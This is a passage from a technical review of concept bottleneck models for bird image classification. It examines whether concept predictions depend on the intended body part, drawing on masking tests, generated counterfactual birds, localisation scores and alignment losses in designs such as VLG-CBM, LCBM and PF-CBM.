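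The 0.5 threshold can also hide changes, because a prediction that falls from 0.99 to 0.51 counts as unchanged. Saralajew and colleagues avoid this by measuring how far the concept's value falls. In their test of a concept embedding model (CEM), blurring the named part barely lowered that value but changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. This can happen because the label predictor uses the concept's whole vector, which can change while the displayed value stays almost the same. A user who reads only the concept values would not see why the species changed.

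Saralajew and colleagues also tested a model with more constraints on its concepts, trained on class-level labels. Masking the head lowered its concept values by 0.755 on average, while masking other parts lowered them by only 0.135. They conclude that the model often relies on the head instead of the part the concept names. Furby and colleagues had seen signs of something similar in ordinary CBMs, where their Layer-wise Relevance Propagation maps often peaked at the eye.

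### Generating a blue jay with a yellow crown

In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) replaced parts instead of removing them. They generated 38,400 realistic pictures of birds, each with one attribute that is not normal for its species, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. Image generators tend to draw an ordinary blue jay when given this description, so the team developed *Tied Diffusion Guidance* to produce the altered birds.

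A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing a little predicted noise at each step. Bader and colleagues generate two pictures in parallel from the same starting noise. The prompt for the reference picture describes a blue jay with a yellow crown, and the prompt for the guide picture describes any bird with a yellow crown. Let $\epsilon_i^{R}$ and $\epsilon_i^{G}$ be the noise predicted at position $i$ of the reference and guide pictures. At each step, the method replaces the reference prediction with

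$$\tilde{\epsilon}_i = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\epsilon_i^{R} + \epsilon_i^{G}\big) & \text{where the two predictions are similar,} \\ \epsilon_i^{R} & \text{elsewhere.} \end{cases}$$

The threshold for "similar" starts so high that the method averages everything, then falls to zero. The early steps carry the yellow crown into the reference picture, and the later steps let that picture develop into a blue jay. The method then discards the guide picture.

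To check the pictures, Bader and colleagues first kept only the 33 species for which a bird classifier recognised every unedited generated picture. They then used a model that answers questions about images to look for the new attribute in 500 pictures of each combination of species and attribute, and kept the 50 in which the model was most confident. Finally, four volunteers inspected a sample, and the researchers removed unreliable attributes and combinations. The final set has 768 combinations, covering 32 attributes. For the 17 attributes that are also among the usual 112 concepts, the volunteers judged 98.9% of the labels in the sample correct. For the same attributes in CUB, the labels of individual photographs agreed with the class-level labels only 57.5% of the time.

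### New attributes missed and old ones kept

Bader and colleagues measured how often a model recognised the new attribute and how often it correctly reported the old one as absent. The table replaces the second measure with its complement, the share of images in which the model still predicted the old attribute. The first three rows are hypothetical predictors, included for comparison.

| Predictor | New attribute recognised | Old attribute still predicted |
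|---|---|---|
| Uses only the named part, without errors | 100% | 0% |
| Outputs the usual concepts of the species | 0% | 100% |
| Always outputs "absent" | 0% | 0% |
| Independent CBM, class-level labels | 40.8% | 48.4% |
| Joint CBM, class-level labels | 34.3% | 46.0% |
| Independent CBM, labels for each photograph | 32.8% | 26.4% |
| One network per concept | 0.39% | 0% |
| CEM | 45.7% | 12.8% |
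| People | 94.0% | 3.2% |

The independent and joint CBMs were about 97% accurate on ordinary CUB photographs. But on the generated birds, they were more likely to predict the removed attribute than the one shown.

Bader and colleagues stress that every model recognised the new attribute less often than the 50% expected from chance. That baseline is too strict for predictors that rarely output "present". A predictor that guessed "present" 10% of the time would score 10% in both columns, so the difference between the columns is more informative. The CEM does much better than the ordinary CBMs by this measure, since it predicted the new attribute more than three times as often as the old one. The comparison is approximate because the two columns cover somewhat different sets of attributes.

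They conclude that the models infer concepts from the species. In one example, a CBM output exactly the usual blue jay concepts for a bird with a yellow crown. But a model that always did this would have predicted the old attribute in every image, and the ordinary CBMs dropped it in about half. The CBMs evidently respond to the changed part to some extent, or sometimes mistake the generated bird for another species.

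With labels for individual photographs, the independent CBM was no better at recognising new attributes, though it more often stopped predicting old ones. This is weak evidence against the view that such labels would solve the problem, because CUB's original labels are noisy. Separate networks for each concept, which limited the side effects among the 3D shapes, almost always output "absent" here.

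Vision-language models, on which label-free CBMs depend, were given a different task. For each attribute, such as crown colour, they chose one value or "none", so random guessing would be right 9.3% of the time. They picked the new attribute in 39.2% to 46.8% of images and the old one in 18.3% to 26.9%, while people picked the new one in 92.4%. Training on far more varied images therefore did not stop the species' usual appearance from influencing the models' answers.

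### Wrong features or unfamiliar birds

A low score on new attributes does not prove that a predictor uses the wrong part. Suppose that a predictor for "yellow crown" uses only the crown, but every yellow crown in its training data blends into a yellow face. It may fail to generalise to a yellow crown surrounded by blue feathers, even though it uses the intended features.

That explanation works less well when the predictor keeps the old attribute. A predictor that used only the crown would have to classify yellow as blue, and it is more plausible that the rest of the blue jay influenced the prediction. The 48.4% in the table is therefore stronger evidence of unintended features than the 40.8%.

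A model trained only on photographs could also make errors on generated pictures because they are synthetic. The bird classifier's perfect results on unedited generated pictures make this less likely, but that classifier was a different network with a different task. A better control would be the CBMs' own concept accuracy on generated birds with no replaced attribute, which the published results do not include.

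The generated birds can also differ from the real species in more than one attribute. In the human check, volunteers recognised the intended species more than half of the time for 27 of the 33 species, and more than 90% of the time for only ten. Bader and colleagues argue that the extra differences do not matter as long as the new attribute is visible, since the variety makes the test broader. That is reasonable for measuring recognition, but it makes the cause of an error harder to find, because a wrong prediction may come from one of the unplanned changes.

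An automatic check could catch such changes if the test edited existing photographs. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) applies such a check to the edited images it uses to test vision-language models' explanations. The check outlines the object that the editor was supposed to change, then requires enough change inside the outline and little outside it. With pairs of photographs that pass, researchers could also test whether a CBM's predictions for other concepts stayed the same after the edit, which the SUB scores do not measure.

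The choice of edit may also explain why the CEM looks worse in one study than in the other. Saralajew and colleagues blurred the named part, which removes its texture but can leave much of its colour, and many bird concepts are colours. If a predictor used only the wing's colour, its prediction might barely change. The generated birds have a different colour, and the CEM stopped predicting the old attribute on them 87.2% of the time. Each study trained its own models, so other differences could also contribute.

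### Text and tables

The same kind of test could work outside images. In a restaurant review, for example, a researcher could delete the sentence about the food and check whether the predicted value of "good food" changes while "friendly service" stays the same. Deleting a sentence leaves a more natural input than covering part of a bird with a black disc. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) provides generators for labelled CBM datasets that let researchers choose the data type, concepts and label quality. These generators could supply material for such tests, although the paper's own demonstrations concern how well CBMs support human decisions and automate routine tasks.

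## Models trained to predict concepts from the right region

The training losses of an ordinary CBM contain no term for location, so several groups have added one. Some use a loss on the feature map or the saliency map, others use labels from an object detector, and one design ties each concept to a named body part. Most of these changes produce maps that fit the named part better, with little or no drop in species accuracy. Fewer of the experiments test whether the predicted concepts also depend more on that part.

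### The concept trustworthiness score

Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, wanted one number for comparing many models on CUB. For each concept in an image, they find the strongest point of the saliency map and centre a box of 90 × 90 pixels on it. The concept passes if the annotated location of its part lies inside this box. Let $q_c$ be the pass rate of concept $c$ over all the images that contain it. The *concept trustworthiness score* is the average of these rates over all $C$ concepts:

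$$S = \frac{q_1 + q_2 + \dots + q_C}{C}$$

This resembles the distance pointing game of Furby and colleagues, but uses a cut-off instead of an average distance. Huang and colleagues also crop each photograph to the bird and resize it, because when the bird is small in the photograph, one box could contain several of its parts.

Ordinary CBMs scored between 11.7% and 26.2% across networks. If the cropped images were 224 pixels wide, the usual size for these networks, a randomly placed box would contain a part in the middle of the image about 16% of the time, since $(90/224)^2 \approx 0.16$. The ordinary CBMs built on convolutional networks were therefore only slightly better than chance, and the three built on vision transformers were no better than chance. The maps for these models came from Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM. In the chest x-ray tests, Grad-CAM localised findings less well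 on a vision transformer than on DenseNet-121, so the attribution method may explain some of the low scores.

### Prototypes and three alignment losses

Huang and colleagues blame the low scores on average pooling, the step that averages the last feature map over all positions before the network predicts any concept. Their model replaces it with 2,000 *prototypes*, trainable vectors that can each come to represent a part such as a beak. Let $z_u$ be the feature vector in cell $u$ of the last feature map. The activation of prototype $p_j$ is its highest similarity to any cell,

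$$a_j = \max_u \, \mathrm{Sim}(z_u, p_j),$$

and a linear layer predicts the concepts from these activations. The map for a concept is the average of the similarity maps of its ten most important prototypes.

This design makes it clear which cells the prediction uses. But Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a cell in a deep layer need not represent the part of the image at the same position. They add two losses to bring the two into line, and a third to keep concepts apart:

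- *Cross-layer alignment* compares the similarities between all pairs of cells in the last layer with those in an early layer, which is closer to the pixels. The loss is low when the two patterns match.
- *Cross-image alignment* flips or rotates the image and penalises the difference between the new feature map and the old one flipped or rotated in the same way.
- *Prediction alignment* uses groups of concepts that concern the same part. The loss is low when the map centres within a group coincide and those of different groups are far apart.

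None of these losses uses the location of a part. The third uses only information about which concepts describe the same part, such as "black wing" and "striped wing". The table shows the trustworthiness score for three of the eight networks.

| Model | ResNet-18 | DenseNet-121 | Swin-S (transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 22.6% | 24.6% | 11.7% |
| Post-hoc CBM (adds concepts to a trained network) | 34.1% | 46.4% | 12.7% |
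| Prototypes only | 44.6% | 45.9% | 30.2% |
| With cross-layer alignment | 51.2% | 49.6% | 35.3% |
| With cross-layer and prediction alignment | 57.6% | 65.5% | 38.9% |
| With all three losses | 62.8% | 70.2% | 42.4% |

Across the eight networks, the full model scored about 40 points higher than an ordinary CBM. Species accuracy remained about as high. With ResNet-18, it was 78.6%, compared with 77.2% for the ordinary CBM and 78.8% for a network without concepts.

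The first two rows of the table use Grad-CAM++ maps and the others use prototype maps, so part of the 40-point difference may come from the change in map type. The last four rows are easier to compare with each other, but even there, the prediction alignment loss acts directly on the map positions that the score measures.

The cross-image loss cannot rule out a feature map that mixes information from the whole image. Suppose that each cell contains the features of its own patch, $\varphi(x_u)$, plus the average over all $n$ patches:

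$$z_u = \varphi(x_u) + \frac{1}{n} \sum_v \varphi(x_v)$$

If flipping a patch does not change its features, flipping the image rearranges the cells but leaves their average unchanged. The loss is then exactly zero, even though every cell contains information about every part of the bird.

Huang and colleagues therefore also measured concept accuracy before and after setting the pixels of the relevant part to zero. Accuracy fell considerably more in the full model than in the version with prototypes alone, although both were about equally accurate on unaltered photographs. In an ordinary CBM, removing the head of one bird had lowered the prediction for "gray forehead" only from 86.4% to 82.7%. The alignment losses evidently changed which pixels affect the predictions, not just the maps. But the test does not show whether the prediction for a forehead concept stays the same when the belly changes.

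### Concepts from language models and CLIP

Human concept labels like those of CUB are expensive to collect, so *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) trains models without them. A language model lists the visual features of each class, and CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, scores how well each feature matches each image. A concept layer learns to reproduce these scores, and a sparse linear layer then predicts the class. In Knab and colleagues' terms, the language model provides the *semantics* of the concepts (which ones to use and what they mean), while CLIP provides their *grounding* (how to detect them in data).

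This kind of grounding does not involve a location, because CLIP compares the phrase with the whole photograph. Suppose the language model lists "long tail with white stripes" for a species, and a branch hides the tail in one photograph. The head and plumage may be enough to produce a high score, because captions that mention this species often go with pictures of such tails. The concept layer then has a high target for a tail that is not visible. Majority-vote labels cause the same problem, but CLIP's scores are produced without anyone looking at the photograph.

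The list of concepts can also be faulty. In *VLG-CBM*, Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) found phrases such as "loud music" among the concepts of an earlier label-free model. No region of a photograph could be the intended feature for that concept.

High species accuracy does not show that automatically generated concepts are sound. Srivastava and colleagues prove this for a concept layer with random weights. Let $z$ be the vector of $d$ numbers that summarises the image, and let the $k$ concept values be $Wz$, with $W$ drawn at random. For any linear classifier with weights $w$ on $z$, the best linear classifier on the random concepts has an expected squared error of at most

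$$\lambda_{\max} \Big(1 - \frac{k}{d}\Big) \lVert w \rVert^2 \;\text{ if } k < d, \qquad 0 \;\text{ if } k \ge d,$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of $z$. With at least $d$ random concepts, the final layer can undo $W$ and recover all of $z$. On CUB, 512 random concepts gave a species accuracy of 68.9% even when each species could use only five of them on average. Under the same limit, the label-free CBM reached 53.5%.

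### Labels from an object detector

Srivastava and colleagues still take the phrases from a language model, but they replace CLIP's scores with the output of Grounding DINO, a detector that draws boxes around whatever a phrase describes. For each training photograph, they prompt the detector with the phrases listed for its species and discard boxes with a confidence below 0.15. They label a concept present if at least one box remains, and they drop from the model any concept that never gets a box. If the tail is hidden, a good detector draws no box, so the concept is correctly labelled absent.

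On the human-labelled CUB concepts, the detector found 97% of the concepts that were present, but about 28% of its detections were wrong. Raising the confidence threshold from 0.10 to 0.20 lowered the share of present concepts it found from 99% to 87% and left the share of wrong detections almost unchanged, so the detector's confidence hardly separates right boxes from wrong ones. The prompt contains only phrases for the bird's own species, so a wrong box usually adds a concept typical of that species, which is similar to the errors in class-level labels.

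VLG-CBM also makes little use of where the boxes are. Its loss compares predicted concepts with present-or-absent labels, and the concept layer receives a single vector for the whole image. The model uses box locations only in an extra training step, which sometimes crops a photograph to one box and makes that box's concept the only target. Species accuracy was 75.7% without such crops, 75.8% when 20% of the training images were cropped and 72.3% when all were. Species accuracy does not measure whether the crops improved localisation.

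A later comparison by Jeon and colleagues suggests that the detector made VLG-CBM's concepts more accurate but didn't help the model locate them. They used GPT-4o to check whether the concepts that contributed most to each species prediction were present in the photograph. By this check, 68% were present for VLG-CBM and 45% for the label-free CBM. But the highlighted area for a concept contained the named part in 54% of cases for VLG-CBM, compared with 65% for the label-free CBM, which was trained without bounding boxes.

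Accurate labels for each photograph do not solve the problem alone either. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) reports how often a concept's activation lay closer to its own part of the bird than to other parts. The rate was 0.519 with class-level labels and 0.569 with labels for each photograph, where chance is 0.5.

### One map for each concept

Benou and Riklin Raviv (2025), in *Show and Tell*, give each concept a map instead of a single score. They make the training targets by drawing a red circle at each of 7 × 7 positions in the image and having CLIP score the whole image each time, because CLIP gives more weight to a circled area. Their model, SALF-CBM, learns to predict these 49 scores for every concept and averages each map to get the concept's value. Users can edit the map in one region and see how the class prediction changes.

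They chose circles over crops to preserve the context around each position. The score for a circle on the branch can therefore still depend on the bird's head, and "long tail with white stripes" may score highly on the branch. Their localisation test doesn't rule this out, because it shows that the model can find a whole object, such as a goose, but not that it can tell the goose's wing from its tail. Using concepts such as "an image of a goose", the maps separated the object from its background correctly for 76.9% of pixels, compared with 73.0% for the best of six attribution methods.

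The locality-aware CBM (LCBM) of Jeon and colleagues uses crops. CLIP scores each patch of the photograph separately, which indicates the concepts that could be present there. The model also learns one prototype per concept, and the similarity between the prototype and each cell gives a target map $M_k$ for concept $k$. Let $F_u$ be the feature vector in cell $u$ and $\bar{\gamma}_k$ the gradient of the concept value, averaged over the cells. The influence of a cell on the concept, and the loss that compares it with the target map, are

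$$V_{k,u} = F_u \cdot \bar{\gamma}_k, \qquad L_{\mathrm{local}} = \sum_k D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{softmax}(V_k) \,\big\|\, \mathrm{softmax}(M_k)\big).$$

The influence map $V_k$ is Grad-CAM without the step that removes negative values. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is large when $V_k$ has much of its weight in cells where $M_k$ has little. The loss therefore penalises attribution outside the region the prototype locates. It requires no human labels for concepts or locations.

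| Model, on CUB | Species accuracy | Highlighted area contains the part | Overlap with the part's box | Concept value left after deleting the part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM | 73.2% | 65.3% | 28.3% | 87.2% |
| VLG-CBM | 76.5% | 53.8% | 22.7% | 90.4% |
| LCBM | 75.2% | 72.4% | 29.7% | 79.3% |

The two middle columns use Grad-CAM, which is almost exactly what the loss trains, so LCBM was likely to do well on them. Its highlighted areas also seem to be larger. The overlap is the area shared by the highlighted region and the box, divided by the area that either covers. LCBM's highlighted region covers 51% of the box on average, and the label-free CBM's covers 38%. If these averages described a typical image with a box of area 1, the highlighted regions would have areas of

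$$\frac{0.51}{0.297} - 1 + 0.51 \approx 1.2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.38}{0.283} - 1 + 0.38 \approx 0.7.$$

A larger highlighted area is more likely to contain the part by chance. On photographs of cars, the highlighted area contained the part in 71.6% of cases, compared with 38.3% for the label-free CBM. This improvement is too large for the area's size to be the main explanation.

### A fixed link between concepts and body parts

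Ramachandram (2026), in *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention*, restricts the architecture itself. His model, PF-CBM, starts from DINOv3, a vision transformer that stays frozen during training and converts a photograph into 32 × 32 patch vectors. Twelve *part queries*, one each for the beak, wing, tail and so on, collect information from these patches. The weight that query $p$ gives to patch $u$ is a softmax over the scores

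$$S_{p,u} = \frac{Q_p \cdot K_u}{\sqrt{m}} + \log(g_u + \varepsilon) - \frac{\lVert u - \mu_p \rVert^2}{2\sigma_p^2}.$$

The first term measures how well the patch's key vector $K_u$ matches the query vector $Q_p$, where $m$ is their length. The second lowers the score of patches whose gate $g_u$ is close to 0, which probably belong to the background. The constant $\varepsilon$ is tiny. The third term gives higher scores to patches nearer $\mu_p$, which starts at the average position of the part in the training photographs. The weighted sum of the patches is the *part token*. A fixed table assigns each of 293 concepts to one part token, so the layer that predicts "black wing" receives only the wing token. The other 19 concepts, which describe the size and shape of the whole bird, use a separate token with no preferred position.

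An additional loss moves the centre of each query's attention towards the marked point for its part. Ramachandram varied the number of training photographs with marked parts and measured how often the patch with the highest attention weight was within one patch of the marked point. A patch chosen at random would be that close less than 1% of the time.

| Photographs with marked parts | Attention at the right part | Species accuracy |
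|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0% | 86.4% |
| 27 | 52.8% | 88.5% |
| 54 | 60.1% | 88.7% |
| 539 | 67.0% | 88.8% |
| 5,394 (all) | 70.4% | 88.9% |

Marking the parts in 27 photographs takes so little work that the need for location labels is no longer a serious objection in a domain like this one. PF-CBM also classifies species far more accurately than the other designs, but probably mostly because it uses DINOv3 and a larger set of 312 concepts. With the usual 112 concepts, its species accuracy was 82.8%.

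Correct localisation does not prevent concept leakage. Ramachandram also trained a sequential version of the model, which had lower species accuracy than the joint version (77.1% compared with 89.0%) and lower attention at the right part (64.2% compared with 70.8%). When he corrupted half of the concepts at random, the sequential model lost nearly all its accuracy, while the joint model lost hardly any. The joint model must therefore encode much more about the species in its concept values than the named concepts cover, even though its attention is better placed.

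### A well-placed map can hide the wrong pixels

The link between concepts and parts, which Ramachandram calls "a structural guarantee", ensures that the wing concepts receive nothing from the beak token. It doesn't ensure that they depend only on the wing's pixels. In a vision transformer, every patch vector can take in information from all the other patches at each layer, so the DINOv3 vector at the wing may contain information about the tail's colour before PF-CBM's part queries use it. Deep convolutional networks have a similar problem, because a cell in the last layer usually receives input from most of the image.

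An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Let $w$ be 1 if the wing is black and 0 if it is pale, and define $t$ the same way for the tail. Suppose earlier layers have mixed the two, so that the cell at the wing contains $0.1w + 0.9t$. Suppose also that the predictor for "black wing" outputs the value of this cell alone.

| Bird | Output for "black wing" | Cell used |
|---|---|---|
| Black wing, black tail | 1 | wing |
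| Black wing, pale tail | 0.1 | wing |
| Pale wing, black tail | 0.9 | wing |
| Pale wing, pale tail | 0 | wing |

This predictor would get perfect scores for trustworthiness and on Ramachandram's attention test, and it could satisfy the attribution loss of Jeon and colleagues, even though the tail almost completely determines its output. All of these measures stop at a deep feature map. An attribution method that continues to the pixels could reveal the problem. With a pale bird as the baseline, Integrated Gradients would give the black tail a score of 0.9 and the black wing 0.1.

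There is some evidence that real models behave partly like this. Without the loss on attention, PF-CBM's attention was in the wrong place 92% of the time, but its average concept AUC was 0.733, only slightly lower than the 0.757 it reached with all parts marked. The frozen patch vectors may carry information about the named part to other positions, or the model may infer the concept from other parts. A test that changes the image could have distinguished these explanations, but the metrics Ramachandram lists don't include one.

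The deletion test of Jeon and colleagues changes the image by setting all the pixels in a part's box to zero. LCBM's concept values then fell by 0.177 on average, to 79.3% of what they had been, which implies a drop from roughly 0.85 to 0.68. LCBM counts a concept as present when its value is above 0.5, so a typical concept would still count as present without its part. LCBM does depend more on the named part than the models it was compared with, whose values fell by 0.09 and 0.11, but its maps improved much more clearly than its dependence on the right pixels. The drop was larger on photographs of skin diseases, where deleting the lesion lowered the average value from roughly 0.80 to 0.52. Neither result separates the effect of removing the part from the effect of adding an unfamiliar black rectangle.

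Some newer models produce a map separately from the concept prediction. *SL-CBM* (2026) predicts concepts from a summary of the image, as usual, and adds a branch that learns saliency maps from a separate image feature. The branch could mark the wing correctly while the concept prediction uses information from the whole bird. *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) strengthens or weakens a concept's features, generates a new image from them and marks the pixels that change. It starts with small adjustments because large ones also alter correlated features. The marked pixels show where the generator draws the concept, which may differ from the pixels the model used to detect it.

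### Removing the rest of the image from the computation

A model can guarantee that a concept depends on one region only if nothing outside that region enters the calculation. Let $R$ be the region for concept $j$ and $x_R$ the pixels inside it. If the prediction has the form

$$g_j(x) = h_j(x_R),$$

then no change outside $R$ can affect it as long as $R$ stays the same. If $R$ is also the concept's local region, this is the condition that Raman and colleagues set for a concept predictor, and it holds without any special training.

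VLG-CBM and LCBM meet this condition only in parts of their training. VLG-CBM trains on some cropped images, and LCBM uses CLIP scores for separate patches, but both predict a new image's concepts from the whole image. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) comes closer with SEG-MIL-CBM, which uses a detector and a segmentation network to divide the image into meaningful regions, then combines them into a prediction that shows how much each region contributed. A region's contribution cannot contain information from elsewhere if the network encodes each region from its own pixels, but it can if the network encodes the whole image first and then divides the feature map, as with the cells in the example above.

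The guarantee also depends on how the model chooses $R$. A detector that uses the whole photograph may place the box for "tail" differently for different species, so the shape of the box would carry information about the species. A rectangle around the wing may include part of the back. Even with a perfect outline of the wing, the predictor can use the wrong feature, such as the wing's pattern when predicting its colour.

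Scoring regions separately also removes context that a prediction may legitimately need, such as the lighting when judging a wing's colour or the width of the chest when judging whether a heart is enlarged. When Jeon and colleagues reduced the patches for CLIP from 56 to 32 pixels, the highlighted regions covered about 43% of the part's box instead of about 50%, probably because CLIP could no longer identify which part a small patch showed. But losing context does not always reduce performance much. MedicalPatchNet, the chest x-ray classifier that scores patches separately, had almost the same average AUC as a standard network, although it predicts findings directly, without a concept bottleneck.
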